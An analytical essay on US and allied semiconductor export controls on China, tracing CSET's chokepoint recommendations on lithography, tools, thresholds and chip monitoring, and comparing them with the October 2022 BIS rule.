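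Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of strategic asset. One is a good that a country cannot do without, that has few substitutes, and that comes from a small group of foreign suppliers. A firm that imports such a good has reason to choose the best product, but it suffers only part of the harm to its country if the supply stops. Their historical example is nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply, and the British blockade in the First World War cut Germany off from it. They put integrated circuits in the same category from 1980 onwards, and Khan called AI chips "an archetypal technology" of this type.

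Ding and Dafoe distinguish these goods from things like stealth technology, which a country does not need to keep buying. By that test, photoresists are a better example than lithography machines, which last for years. Ding and Dafoe also stress that a good can become more or less strategic over time, and that export restrictions can slow innovation in the country that imposes them.

Khan's other source was *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), in which Farrell and Newman argue that global economic networks tend to run through a few hubs, because large hubs are efficient and newcomers join where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. They call cutting others off the "chokepoint effect". The state also needs laws and institutions that let it use its authority in these ways. Their main cases are the internet and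 the SWIFT system, which banks use to send each other payment messages. The United States could cut a country off from SWIFT only as long as its allies agreed. Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing.

CSET usually uses "chokepoint" to mean a supplier that a country depends on and cannot replace. Farrell and Newman distinguish this older, simpler idea of vulnerability from the power of hubs. China's need for ASML's machines mostly fits the older idea. The Huawei rule of August 2020 comes closer to their theory, because the United States used the central position of American toolmakers to stop a Taiwanese foundry from serving a Chinese customer.

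The difference affects how long a chokepoint should last. A country that wants to get around a hub has to persuade many others to move with it, whereas a country that depends on a foreign machine only has to build one that works well enough. CSET's case therefore depends more on how hard the machines are to copy than on networks keeping their shape. Farrell and Newman themselves expect networks to do so only in the short to medium term.

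In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines a chokepoint as a position in a network that gives "a bargaining advantage over others". Khan had a similar advantage in mind for finished chips, since China would be open to conditions on their use if it still had to import them. For the most advanced chipmaking machines, however, the aim was to deny them to China altogether.

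### Headquarters, market shares and old data

Khan and colleagues assigned firms to countries by their headquarters, and warned that this might not fully capture how competitive a country is. In fabrication, American firms had 33 per cent of the market, but according to Khan only 10 per cent of the world's fab capacity was in the United States. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures revenue and the second measures capacity. About 20 per cent of capacity was in China, and foreign companies owned more than two-fifths of that. Toolmakers have factories abroad too. The American firm Teradyne made most of its chip testers in China.

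Khan and colleagues applied the headquarters rule inconsistently. Their American share of EDA software must include Mentor Graphics, which had about 15 per cent of the market, even though the German company Siemens had owned it since 2017. But they listed the Finnish wafer maker Okmetic as Chinese because a Chinese state fund had bought it. For export controls, it would be more useful to know whose laws apply to the people and factories that do the work.

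A more serious problem is that market shares reflect what customers chose when they could buy from anyone. In 2017 Chinese toolmakers supplied only 5 per cent of the equipment market in China, where fabs could still import most of the tools they wanted. A ban would push those fabs towards Chinese machines they had passed over, giving the toolmakers revenue and practice.

A low market share can also understate a country's ability. Chinese firms had less than 3 per cent of the market for tools that etch insulating layers, yet TSMC was using etching tools from a Chinese company, AMEC, on its 7 and 5 nm production lines, though not for the finest features. Khan and colleagues rated China's capability in this area as high. Their ratings are a better guide to substitutes than the market shares are, but they describe what Chinese firms could do around 2020 and are of little use for predicting how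 fast those firms would improve.

Most of the data are from 2019, and the packaging shares are from 2018. Some Chinese firms were already promising to fill the gaps. The lithography company SMEE planned an ArF immersion machine for 28 nm chips by 2021 or 2022, and Kingsemi said it would have equipment for processing EUV photoresists by 2022. Khan and colleagues were sceptical about SMEE, because turning a prototype into a machine fit for mass production can take years, and Chinese fabs were not yet using even SMEE's 90 nm machines for mass production.

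### Packaging and memory

Khan and colleagues saw that packaging was becoming more important. The number of transistors on processors and memory chips had grown much faster than the number of connections between the two, which made packaging a bottleneck for performance. But their main table combines all packaging in one row, and much of it was the older, labour-intensive kind in which China was strong. Their more detailed figures show that China had 21 per cent of the market among specialist packaging companies, but only 6 per cent of the packaging that chipmakers did themselves. Khan and colleagues rated China's capability in this second category as minimal.

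The map also left out TSMC's packaging, on which Nvidia's H100 later relied. To calculate each country's share of packaging, Khan and colleagues assumed that foundries did none, although they knew that TSMC did some.

Khan and colleagues did not discuss high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the abbreviation appears only in the title of a cited news article about a Chinese GPU. They treated memory as close to a commodity, in which producers compete mostly on price and Chinese firms could do well. ChangXin, a Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers, was building enough capacity for 3 per cent of world output. They concluded that memory design was "unlikely to remain a major chokepoint for China". But HBM is much harder to make than ordinary DRAM, which is why Huawei later relied on its stockpile of foreign HBM.

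## The controls CSET recommended, and in what order

CSET's proposal began with lithography, which Khan in December 2019 called the primary chokepoint in China's chip supply chain. He listed deposition, etching and process control as secondary chokepoints. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could agree to stop selling China EUV and ArF immersion machines, with the threshold at either 45 or 65 nm. Extending the controls to 90 nm would achieve little, because the Chinese company SMEE was already working on a 90 nm machine and 90 nm AI chips are much slower than the best ones. If the allies also withheld other advanced tools, Chinese fabs would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90 nm chips.

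Khan was still cautious because toolmakers would lose revenue, at least in the short run. Applied Materials, then the largest of them, earned 30 per cent of its revenue in China. Toolmakers might also move operations to countries without controls, as satellite makers had done when the United States restricted satellite exports, and China might retaliate.

Two months later Flynn argued that the order of the controls matters. If the United States banned sales of AI chips while Chinese fabs could still buy foreign chipmaking machines, China would invest in those fabs and learn to make the chips itself. Flynn therefore wanted controls on the machines first, and controls on chips only for particular users and uses.

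In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Khan and Flynn combined these ideas and added an economic argument. Few companies can afford to make advanced chips: 26 had or planned capacity at 45 nm or below, but only three at 5 nm. A subsidised Chinese fab that reached the most advanced node would therefore take business from American, Taiwanese or South Korean fabs. Khan and Flynn asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to presume denial of export licences for any lithography machine that can make chips at 45 nm or below. They wanted these countries and other allies to do the same for other tools whose production those countries dominate.

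They estimated how this would affect China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity, measured both in wafers and in transistors. The transistor measure gives more weight to advanced fabs, which fit more transistors on each wafer.

| Share of world capacity | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned fabs, by wafers | 15.2% | 10.6% |
| Chinese-owned fabs, by transistors | 3.0% | 0.2% |
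| All fabs in China, by wafers | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| All fabs in China, by transistors | 6.1% | 3.3% |

The last two rows include fabs in China owned by foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, and assume that the controls do not apply to them. More than half of China's capacity, measured in transistors, would then remain, and nearly all of it would be foreign-owned.

The fall to 0.2 per cent is a long-run figure that assumes Chinese fabs lose all their capacity at 45 nm and below because their imported machines wear out and nobody in China can keep them running. By January 2021 Khan expected advanced capacity to "freeze in place or even shrink" and called a failure to repair the old machines more speculative. A freeze would be a much weaker result than a collapse, since China would still have a working industry that could train engineers and test Chinese tools.

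### Slowing the construction of fabs

In the January 2021 brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan ordered the possible controls around three goals. Governments would first try to slow the building of Chinese fabs. If that was politically impossible or failed, they would try to slow Chinese chip design instead. Once either approach had ensured that China depended on imports, they could control who in China received advanced chips.

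| Goal | Option | What governments would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow fab building | 1A | EUV and ArF immersion lithography machines |
| | 1B | Other chipmaking tools that are chokepoints |
| | 1C | All of these tools |
| | 2 | Photomasks, photoresists and the machines that make photomasks |
| | 3 | EDA software that supports Chinese fabs |
| 2. Slow chip design | 4A, 4B | EDA software and design IP for Chinese chip designers |
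| | 5 | Leading foundries' process design kits for Chinese EDA firms |
| 3. Control access to chips | 6A, 6B, 6C | Finished chips, either directly or through the tools, software or designs behind them |
| | 7 | Design IP that Chinese fabs could turn into chips |
| | 8 | Large purchases of cloud computing |

Option 1A is the simplest. It needs the cooperation of only two other governments, and a fab that cannot get lithography machines has no reason to buy the other equipment for a production line. Khan would also have restricted the most important parts of an EUV machine, including its light source, mirrors and laser amplifiers, so that Chinese firms could not buy the parts and assemble their own machines. But the Dutch government might refuse to take part. And if China lacked only lithography, it could spend billions of dollars a year on developing it while importing everything else.

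Option 1B applied if the Dutch refused. The United States and Japan, with help from a few others, could restrict atomic layer etching tools, which remove material a few atoms at a time, as well as advanced ion implanters and inspection tools. Khan expected these controls to lose their effect sooner, because Chinese toolmakers were strongest outside lithography, and to be harder to write. Many of these tools work at several nodes, so a rule cannot separate advanced tools from older ones. Officials would instead have to decide by destination, refusing a tool for a fab at 16 nm or below and approving the same tool for an older fab.

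The older fab might then pass the tool on. Khan thought this unlikely because there was no known case of it in China, and because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's staff to install them. As a precaution, governments could inspect the fabs or refuse licences to any company that also owned an advanced fab.

Option 1C combines the two lists. The United States makes no EUV or ArF immersion machines, so under option 1A it would be asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up sales while formally giving up none of its own. Khan argued that restricting American tools as well would put "skin in the game". It would also serve as insurance, because China would have to replace many kinds of tool at once and might decide that importing chips was easier. The added restrictions would lose American toolmakers fewer sales than it appears, because Chinese fabs without lithography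 machines would stop buying many American tools anyway.

Restrictions on materials, option 2, would work faster, because fabs use up photoresists and need new photomasks for each design. In Khan's example, a dispute between two American allies, Japan restricted exports of photoresists and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea in July 2019, putting Samsung's fabs in jeopardy. Japan lifted the restriction on photoresists that December, but by 2020 South Korean firms were developing their own hydrogen fluoride, another of the restricted materials, and finding new foreign suppliers. The case supports Khan's claim that these controls work quickly, but it also suggests that a capable industry starts looking for replacements within months.

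Option 3 would stop American EDA companies from accepting process design kits from advanced Chinese fabs. EDA software can prepare a design for a particular fab only if the software company has that fab's kit, so customers would have no software for designing chips to be made at those fabs. Export controls may not provide the legal authority for this, because the fab sends information to the American company, which may send nothing back. Khan thought the government might need other powers.

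### The conditions

Khan's conditions for these options included a presumption of denial for license applications whenever the buyer is a Chinese fab, with Congress checking that officials apply it. Officials reviewing applications case by case had usually approved them, so adding a tool to the control list would have changed little without that presumption.

Khan wrote that governments should control an item only if China cannot make it and every country that does make it applies the control. If the United States acted alone, even a lenient licensing policy could do nearly as much harm as a ban, because customers who feared delay or refusal would switch to foreign suppliers. Khan thought agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement would be slow, so he proposed a new group of seven: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. They would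 align their control lists, licensing policies and lists of restricted companies.

Fabs in China owned by American or allied companies could keep receiving tools if they obeyed the controls on chips, but new fabs would not be exempt. Controls on technical data would be strict, partly to stop foreign engineers from servicing machines already in China. Controls on foreign employees in the United States would be lighter, because Khan did not want to drive skilled Chinese engineers out of American firms.

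Khan used the Soviet Union as his historical example of weak enforcement. He cited a 1986 CIA assessment that the Soviet Union had spent $2 billion since the early 1970s to acquire more than 3,000 Western chipmaking machines, enough for 24 fabs, despite Western export controls. Soviet chips were eight to nine years behind, and the CIA estimated that the gap would have been another decade wider without Western technology. The estimate suggests that controls on tools can matter a great deal. But the Soviet purchases show how much equipment a determined government can obtain despite controls, though 1980s machines were far simpler than an EUV system and depended less on the maker's engineers.

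Khan suggested that if China ended its chip subsidies, the United States and its allies could limit their controls to a few core technologies, such as lithography, at 16 nm and below. This offer fits the economic aim of keeping fabs in allied countries better than the security aim, since better chips would help China's military whether or not the state had subsidised the fab. Khan also warned governments not to use export controls for purely economic ends. But the same controls would serve both aims, so Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a distinction between them.

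### Choosing the threshold

In 2019 and 2020 CSET's researchers favoured a threshold of 45 nm, with 65 nm as a possible alternative. By January 2021 Khan called 45 nm the boldest option and thought 28 or 16 nm would be effective for longer. The table sets out the trade-off. Its spending figures are what Khan expected fabs in China to pay in 2021 for tools to make chips at or below each threshold.

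| Threshold | Spending in China | Existing Chinese capacity | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | $9.6 billion | Significant | Moderate in the near term |
| 28 nm | $7.5 billion | Small | High in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | $1.1 billion | Minimal | High in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | None | None | High in the long term, but perhaps too limited to matter |

A high threshold, such as 45 nm, would raise China's computing costs the most. But SMIC already had many of the machines it needed for 40 nm chips, and Chinese toolmakers were working on replacements for the rest. A ban could stop China from adding capacity but have little effect on its existing capacity. China had fewer alternatives at 28 nm, although its toolmakers were trying to build a full set of 28 nm tools.

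With a 16 nm threshold, China would struggle even to maintain the little capacity it had. Chinese toolmakers were not yet making a comprehensive effort at that level, and foreign toolmakers would lose few sales. However, China could keep building 28 nm fabs. A 5 nm threshold would stay effective longest, because China would have to develop EUV, which Khan thought would take at least a decade. But Khan kept it as a last resort because China would still have 7 nm chips and so be only modestly handicapped.

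The 16 nm threshold is hard to enforce with lithography controls alone. Khan liked these controls partly because lithography machines are specific to particular nodes, but fabs use ArF immersion machines for everything from 45 nm to 7 nm. A machine sold to China for making 28 nm chips could also print much finer patterns. To keep China above 16 nm, the allies would have to rely on controls on other equipment, such as the tools fabs need for newer transistor structures, or on checks at each fab.

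The ratings in the last column also largely assume that China's 2020 plans would stay the same. Chinese firms were making little effort to replace 16 nm tools partly because they could still buy them. Flynn had warned that a ban on chips would encourage China to make its own, and a ban on tools encourages Chinese toolmakers in the same way. CSET replied that tools are much harder to copy. That may be right, but then how long a 16 nm threshold lasts depends more on how hard the tools are to copy than on China's lack of interest in replacing them in 2020.

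### What toolmakers would lose

Khan estimated how much money the controls would cost toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Fabs in China were expected to spend $13.2 billion on fab equipment in 2021, and firms from the three countries had 94 per cent of the market. Their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the machines, was 45 per cent. Khan used gross margin instead of revenue because a company that does not sell a machine does not have to build it either. If sales stayed depressed for two years, the loss would be:

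$13.2 billion × 0.94 × 0.45 × 2 = about $11.2 billion

This is the loss from a ban on sales to every fab in China. For a narrower ban, it has to be multiplied by the share of spending that falls under the threshold:

- 45 nm and below: 72.7 per cent of spending, or a loss of about $8.2 billion
- 28 nm and below: 56.4 per cent, or $6.3 billion
- 16 nm and below: 8.2 per cent, or $920 million
- 5 nm and below: no spending, and a minimal loss

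The spending figure includes foreign-owned fabs in China, which Khan wanted to exempt, so the proposed controls would have cost toolmakers less than that amount in the first two years.

The estimate depends heavily on those two years. Khan assumed that other companies would build fabs outside China to replace the Chinese ones, and that toolmakers would then recover their sales. A new leading-edge fab takes about 36 months to build. Khan reduced that to 24 months, subtracting three because toolmakers would still be delivering earlier orders, three because chipmakers would hear about the controls in advance and start planning, and six because machines begin to arrive before a fab is finished.

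Khan and Flynn concluded that toolmakers would suffer "little to no long-term revenue loss" because the world would want the same number of chips wherever they were made. If Chinese fabs could not supply them, other fabs would, and those fabs would need similar machines. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, expected the same after the Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China. He said that if ASML could not sell to one country, "we'll ship it to customer C and country D".

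Some sales would not come back, though. China's subsidies led its fabs to buy more machines than demand for their chips justified. In late 2018 China imported more American chipmaking tools than Taiwan did, despite having less fab capacity. No commercial fab elsewhere would make up for those extra purchases, and Khan left them out of the calculation. The transition might also be slow. If fabs outside China were already full, chip prices would rise, and companies could take years to expand.

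A more serious possibility is that Chinese toolmakers would supply the machines that the ban withheld. Chinese fabs would then keep making chips, no replacement fabs would be needed elsewhere, and foreign toolmakers would permanently lose the sales to competitors that the ban had helped. Wennink's remark is most convincing for EUV, which China was furthest from copying, and least convincing for etching and other tools that Chinese firms could already partly make. By Khan's figures, each further year without recovery would cost toolmakers about $3.2 billion in gross margin at the 28 nm threshold, but only $460 million at 16 nm. Khan called the loss figures "only illustrative".

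Khan proposed that governments compensate toolmakers with research funding equal to the gross margin they lost. The money would go to early-stage work that helps the whole industry, which would also make allied governments more willing to join. A total ban would cost toolmakers $5.6 billion a year in gross margin, while private companies were spending roughly $9.4 billion a year on fab-equipment research. The industry might struggle to absorb that much research money at once, so Khan expected companies to use some of it to replace their own spending.

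### The fallback, and control of finished chips

The second goal was to keep China from gaining the ability to design advanced chips, which it might still lack even if it managed to build advanced fabs. The United States could restrict EDA software and designs for CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs, and the United Kingdom could help restrict core IP.

Khan wanted governments to do this only if controls on tools and materials had failed, and even then narrowly, for example for the most advanced AI training chips. Chinese designers could pirate software that was already on their computers. And if they designed fewer chips, American EDA and design firms would lose income that new fabs elsewhere would not replace. Option 5, which would stop leading foundries from giving their process design kits to China's small EDA companies, carried less risk because those companies brought the foundries almost no business.

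The third goal was to use the dependence that the first two had preserved. Every company with fabs at 10 nm or below was based in the United States, Taiwan or South Korea, so together the three could restrict exports of advanced chips directly. If they could not agree, the United States could act through the foreign direct product rule, because no advanced fab could operate without American tools. TSMC's compliance with the Huawei rule had already shown that this approach worked. Khan still preferred an agreement, since imposing American law on allies could encourage their firms to stop using American products, and suggested that the threat of the rule might help bring one about.

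A third route was the de minimis rule, which depends on how much of a product's content is American. TSMC had reportedly found that American content made up 9 or 10 per cent of its 7 nm production, below the 25 per cent threshold for chips not on the control list. Khan suggested amending the rule to count American chip designs, which would change the calculation because design accounts for well over 25 per cent of the value of chips across the industry.

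The next step would depend on which form of dependence governments had secured. If China lacked advanced fabs, controls on finished chips would be enough. If it had fabs but lacked designs, governments would also have to stop foreign designs from reaching those fabs (option 7). In either case, a Chinese buyer could avoid the controls by renting advanced chips in a foreign data centre, perhaps through a shell company. For large purchases, option 8 would make cloud companies check their customers' identities and plans, and might require a licence. But Khan had not yet identified the right legal power for it.

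### Why CSET would restrict tools but keep selling chips

The American chip industry had already commissioned an estimate of what broad restrictions would cost it. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), a Boston Consulting Group study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, modelled two cases, one in which the Entity List restrictions of early 2020 stay in place and one in which the United States bans all chip sales to Chinese customers.

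| Effect on US chip companies | Existing restrictions | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 16% ($36 billion) | Down 37% ($83 billion) |
| Share of the world market | Down from 48% to 40% | Down from 48% to 30% |
| Research spending | Down 13–25% | Down 30–60% |
| Jobs in the industry | 15,000 lost | 37,000 lost |

Varas and Varadarajan argued that American chip companies lead because they sell all over the world and spend 17 to 20 per cent of their revenue on research, which produces better chips and more sales. Losing sales in China, they argued, would reverse that cycle. They expected South Korea to overtake the United States within a few years of a complete ban, and China to take the lead eventually. They compared this with telecommunications equipment, where three North American leaders cut their research by 45 per cent after the dot-com crash and later ended up owned by European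 competitors, while Chinese firms gained market share.

They divided the chip market into 32 kinds of product and looked for suppliers that could replace American ones. They assumed that Chinese customers worried about further restrictions would move 50 to 100 per cent of their purchases if a foreign competitor already had at least 10 per cent of the world market. They assumed no change without a ban if American companies had more than 90 per cent. The upper estimates of research cuts also assume that companies would cut research to protect their shareholders' returns. The results depend on judgements about how buyers and managers would behave, and the industry that paid for the study had an interest in a high estimate.

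The study is nevertheless a strong argument against banning chips unilaterally. Varas and Varadarajan found established alternatives to American suppliers for 73 per cent of Chinese demand, but Chinese companies with a substantial share of the world market accounted for only 5 per cent. Small Chinese suppliers were emerging for another 23 per cent. For the remaining 45 per cent, the only established alternatives were in other foreign countries, mostly American allies. If those allies took part in a ban, Chinese buyers would lose most of their alternatives. American companies would then keep more of their market share but still lose their revenue from China.

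The study is much less informative about CSET's main proposal because Varas and Varadarajan modelled sales of chips, not of chipmaking tools. Even in their complete-ban scenario, they assumed foreign chipmakers could keep using American tools and software to supply China.

Khan cited the study and largely agreed with it. In response to the objection, Khan recommended acting with allies, concentrating on tools and compensating the companies affected. Governments should still permit chip exports to China "for peaceful, commercial uses", except to the Chinese state, supercomputing organisations, human-rights violators and companies working with the military.

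Khan argued that toolmakers may be able to replace sales lost to export controls, because if a Chinese fab cannot buy a machine, someone else may build a fab and buy it. Chipmakers would have no replacement customer for the chips that Chinese phone makers and internet companies could not buy. They also have much more revenue at stake. In Boston Consulting Group's model, a complete ban would cost American chip companies $83 billion a year, whereas Khan put allied toolmakers' entire revenue from fabs in China at $12.5 billion.

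Continued chip sales would also deny Chinese chipmakers customers. Khan compared China's subsidies of about $15 billion a year with private Chinese spending of "hundreds of billions of dollars" on American and allied chips. The second figure overstates China's own demand, because much of it is for chips that factories in China put into products for export. One estimate in Khan's notes is that China itself consumes less than $100 billion worth of chips a year. But even that is several times the subsidies, so a ban that redirected a large part of it to Chinese suppliers could help them more than the subsidies did.

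The civilian exception would sacrifice little leverage if governments could reliably keep chips from the military. The US Department of Defense uses less than 1 per cent of the world's chips, and Khan thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use much more. Blocking military buyers should therefore reduce sales only slightly. But the exception is also hard to police, because a military that needs so few chips could get them from a tiny fraction of civilian shipments.

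Other critics doubted that any restrictions could hold China back for long. In May 2020 CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China. It predicted that the United States could not stop China from making basic chips, just as it had not stopped Japan or South Korea. CSET's plan was compatible with that prediction because it left China free to make older chips. CSET and these critics disagreed about how long the difficulty of making the most advanced tools could keep China from producing more advanced chips.

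### Monitoring AI chips

Khan also proposed using control over chips to make AI development safer. Training the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of advanced chips, so a government that knows where the chips are has some idea of who could build such systems.

Sellers would first have to report exports of AI chips to countries of concern and later transfers within those countries, including the buyers and the types and numbers of chips. Quarterly reports might be enough. The rules would cover GPUs, FPGAs and AI training ASICs built for data centres, but not the small AI processors in phones. One option was to cover chips that had the raised transistor structures most leading foundries adopted at about 16 nm and exceeded a performance level that only data-centre chips reached. Ordinary CPUs could be exempt because they are too slow and expensive for training advanced AI.

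The United States and its allies could then withhold chips from anyone they found developing AI for military purposes, or developing it so unsafely or unethically that competitors might feel pressure to neglect safety too. Khan gave the example of a foreign government using AI to find software vulnerabilities for a large campaign of cyberattacks. The allies could cut off that government's chip supply while they developed AI systems to defend themselves.

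The foreign direct product rule would be the simplest way to do this. Controls on American chip designs would leave a larger gap, because a few British and Israeli firms designed AI training chips, and a Chinese company could design its own and have TSMC make them. Khan therefore wanted to combine any controls on designs with other measures, including checks on large purchases of cloud computing.

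Governments could use sales records to see who had enough chips to train a powerful system, but they would need intelligence, inspections or some other source to learn what the buyer was training and how carefully. Khan did not define unsafe development or explain how officials would detect it. The proposal also covered only countries of concern. An American or allied company could start a race to neglect safety just as easily, and export controls would not stop it from buying chips at home.

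## The October 2022 controls compared with CSET's advice

Khan's plan would have let American companies keep selling advanced chips to civilian customers in China but not to the Chinese military. In June 2022, four months before the US government imposed its controls, CSET published evidence that officials had no reliable way to tell the two apart.

### What the Chinese military was buying

For CSET's *Silicon Twist*, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu searched about 66,000 purchase records that units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. Zafar reports in *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* that 21,088 of the 66,321 tenders were for equipment, and that keywords for processors and GPUs narrowed these to 323. Of those, 24 were explicitly for GPUs, FPGAs or ASICs.

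The researchers could identify 97 AI chips in those 24 contracts. Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi had designed nearly all of them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them. The researchers also looked for orders of AI chips designed by Chinese companies, including Sugon, Phytium and Huawei's HiSilicon, and found none.

Ninety-seven chips are far too few to train a large AI model. The true number was probably higher, because only 11 of the contracts named a specific product and the PLA awarded nearly 2,000 classified contracts in the same period. However, the records show what the military ordered, not what it received.

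The military placed every order through a Chinese intermediary, which mattered more than the size of the orders. CSET identified seven of these suppliers, and none was on the Entity List or the separate US list of military end users. One of them, Sitonholy, appeared to be an official Nvidia distributor that also supplied Chinese universities. It won an order from the Academy of Military Sciences for Nvidia's Titan V, according to The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military Is Buying American AI Chips* (2022). Another, Beijing Hengsheng, looked like a front company because dozens of other consultancies in Beijing used the same email addresses. If BIS listed one such company, the military could turn to another, a problem CSET compared to "whack-a-mole".

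CSET concluded that none of the 97 chips was likely to have needed an export licence from any government. Most were GPUs, which were not on the control list. The American rule on military buyers did not cover chips made in and shipped from other countries, even if an American company had designed them. The PLA also bought finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies, which bought their American chips as civilian customers.

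CSET therefore judged that controls aimed only at military buyers were "likely insufficient". It proposed new controls based on the chips' technical features, which the United States would adopt together with Taiwan and South Korea. In one version of the proposal, the governments would screen the intended users before each export. But Fedasiuk and colleagues rejected an embargo on AI chips because China bought about a quarter of the world's supply, so the damage to American chip companies could be "catastrophic", and because Taiwan and South Korea would be very hard to persuade.

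The proposal did not fully solve the problem described in the paper. A licence requirement would let officials ask who was buying a chip, but a distributor such as Sitonholy could truthfully name a university as the buyer and then sell the next batch to the army. Officials who took the evidence seriously therefore had reason to go further than the proposal.

Later research found the same pattern on a larger scale. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that military units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half the requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, which both came under US controls during those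 years. The bidders ranged from established defence suppliers to companies with a single employee. Costello writes that the PLA "continued acquiring" the chips, but the records do not show whether the restricted ones arrived. The US government sanctioned Sitonholy only in 2024, two years after CSET named it.

In April 2026, CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick found in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the PLA was also adopting commercial AI models that Chinese companies had trained on American-designed chips. Checks on chip buyers could not prevent this, because the buyers really are civilian companies.

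### The rule of 7 October 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the new controls. Those on chipmaking tools took effect on 7 October, those on the activities of Americans on 12 October, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also argued, much as CSET had, that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and military research and industry, had made it harder to tell which goods were for forbidden uses.

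**Chips.** The rule added advanced AI chips to the control list for China. A chip falls under the control if it meets two conditions. First, it must be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting working memory. This matters because training a large model takes many chips that constantly share results. Second, it must reach a certain level of performance:

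trillions of operations per second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

The multiplication puts chips that work with numbers of different bit lengths on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, since its 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second give it a score of 4,992 and its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. A designer could avoid the control by reducing either figure, and Nvidia soon sold China the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections.

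The new entry names GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs, which ended the doubt about whether AI ASICs were on the list. But it targeted chips for training large models, not everything the PLA had been ordering. The Titan V, for example, performs about 110 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 1,760, just over a third of the threshold.

Exporters need a licence to send a listed chip to anyone in China, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A temporary licence let foreign companies keep assembling and testing such chips in China until April 2023 if the final customers were elsewhere.

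**Supercomputers.** Chips below the threshold also need a licence if the exporter knows they are for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). The definition applies whoever owns the machine, so a company's AI cluster could qualify.

**Fabs.** Exporters need a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they know that it is for making or developing chips at an advanced fab in China. A fab counts as advanced if it makes any of these:

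- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat;
- DRAM at 18 nm or below;
- NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

Exporters need a licence to send chipmaking equipment and related goods to a Chinese fab even if they do not know how advanced the fab is. They also need one for anything they know is for developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China, so the rule restricts supplies to Chinese toolmakers as well as fabs. BIS also added certain advanced deposition tools to the control list, including machines that can fill very narrow holes with tungsten or cobalt without leaving gaps.

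**US persons.** American citizens, residents and companies need a licence to ship, help ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the equipment has no American content. For example, an American engineer needs one to repair a Dutch machine there. BIS based the rule on its power to stop Americans from supporting foreign weapons programmes, which it had normally applied only to people who knew they were doing so. The new rule treats work for any advanced Chinese fab as possible support for weapons of mass destruction, whether or not the engineer knows what the chips are for.

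**Goods made abroad.** Three foreign direct product rules extend the controls to foreign factories that use American technology, software or equipment. One covers chips above the threshold bound for China, and another covers items for Chinese supercomputers. The third applies to 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, the chip designers Phytium and Hygon, and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. BIS also closed the route that HiSilicon had once used. A Chinese company that uses American software to design a chip above the threshold now needs a licence to send the design out of China.

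BIS expected about 1,700 more licence applications a year, of which 1,600 would be for chips and the computers that contain them. It expected only about 80 from all the controls on chipmaking, though that is still many more than the seven applications for chipmaking equipment that American firms filed in 2018. These figures are a poor measure of lost sales, because companies seldom apply for licences that they expect BIS to refuse.

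### How closely the rule followed CSET

The table sets the rule beside Khan's recommendations of January 2021, with his numbers for the options.

| Khan's recommendation | October 2022 rule | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict EUV and ArF immersion lithography machines (1A) | No new listing for lithography machines | Left to allies |
| Restrict other chokepoint tools (1B) | Listed some deposition tools; restricted all American items for advanced fabs | Close |
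| Restrict materials and design software for fabs (2, 3) | Covered if under US jurisdiction and for an advanced fab | Partial |
| Set the threshold at 28 or 16 nm | 16/14 nm for logic chips, plus limits for memory | Close |
| Presume denial, but exempt fabs owned by allied companies | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for those fabs | Close |
| Control technical data strictly but foreign employees lightly | Controlled technology for listed items but exempted deemed exports | Close |
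| Restrict Chinese chip designers only as a fallback (4, 5) | No general ban on design software | Close |
| Deny chips to supercomputing organisations | Restricted chips for any supercomputer in China | Close |
| Use the foreign direct product rule if allies do not agree (6B) | Three such rules | Close |
| Allow chip sales for civilian uses | Presumption of denial for every buyer in China | Departs |
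| Control large purchases of cloud computing (8) | No provision | Left out |
| Act with all producing countries or not at all | Acted alone | Departs |

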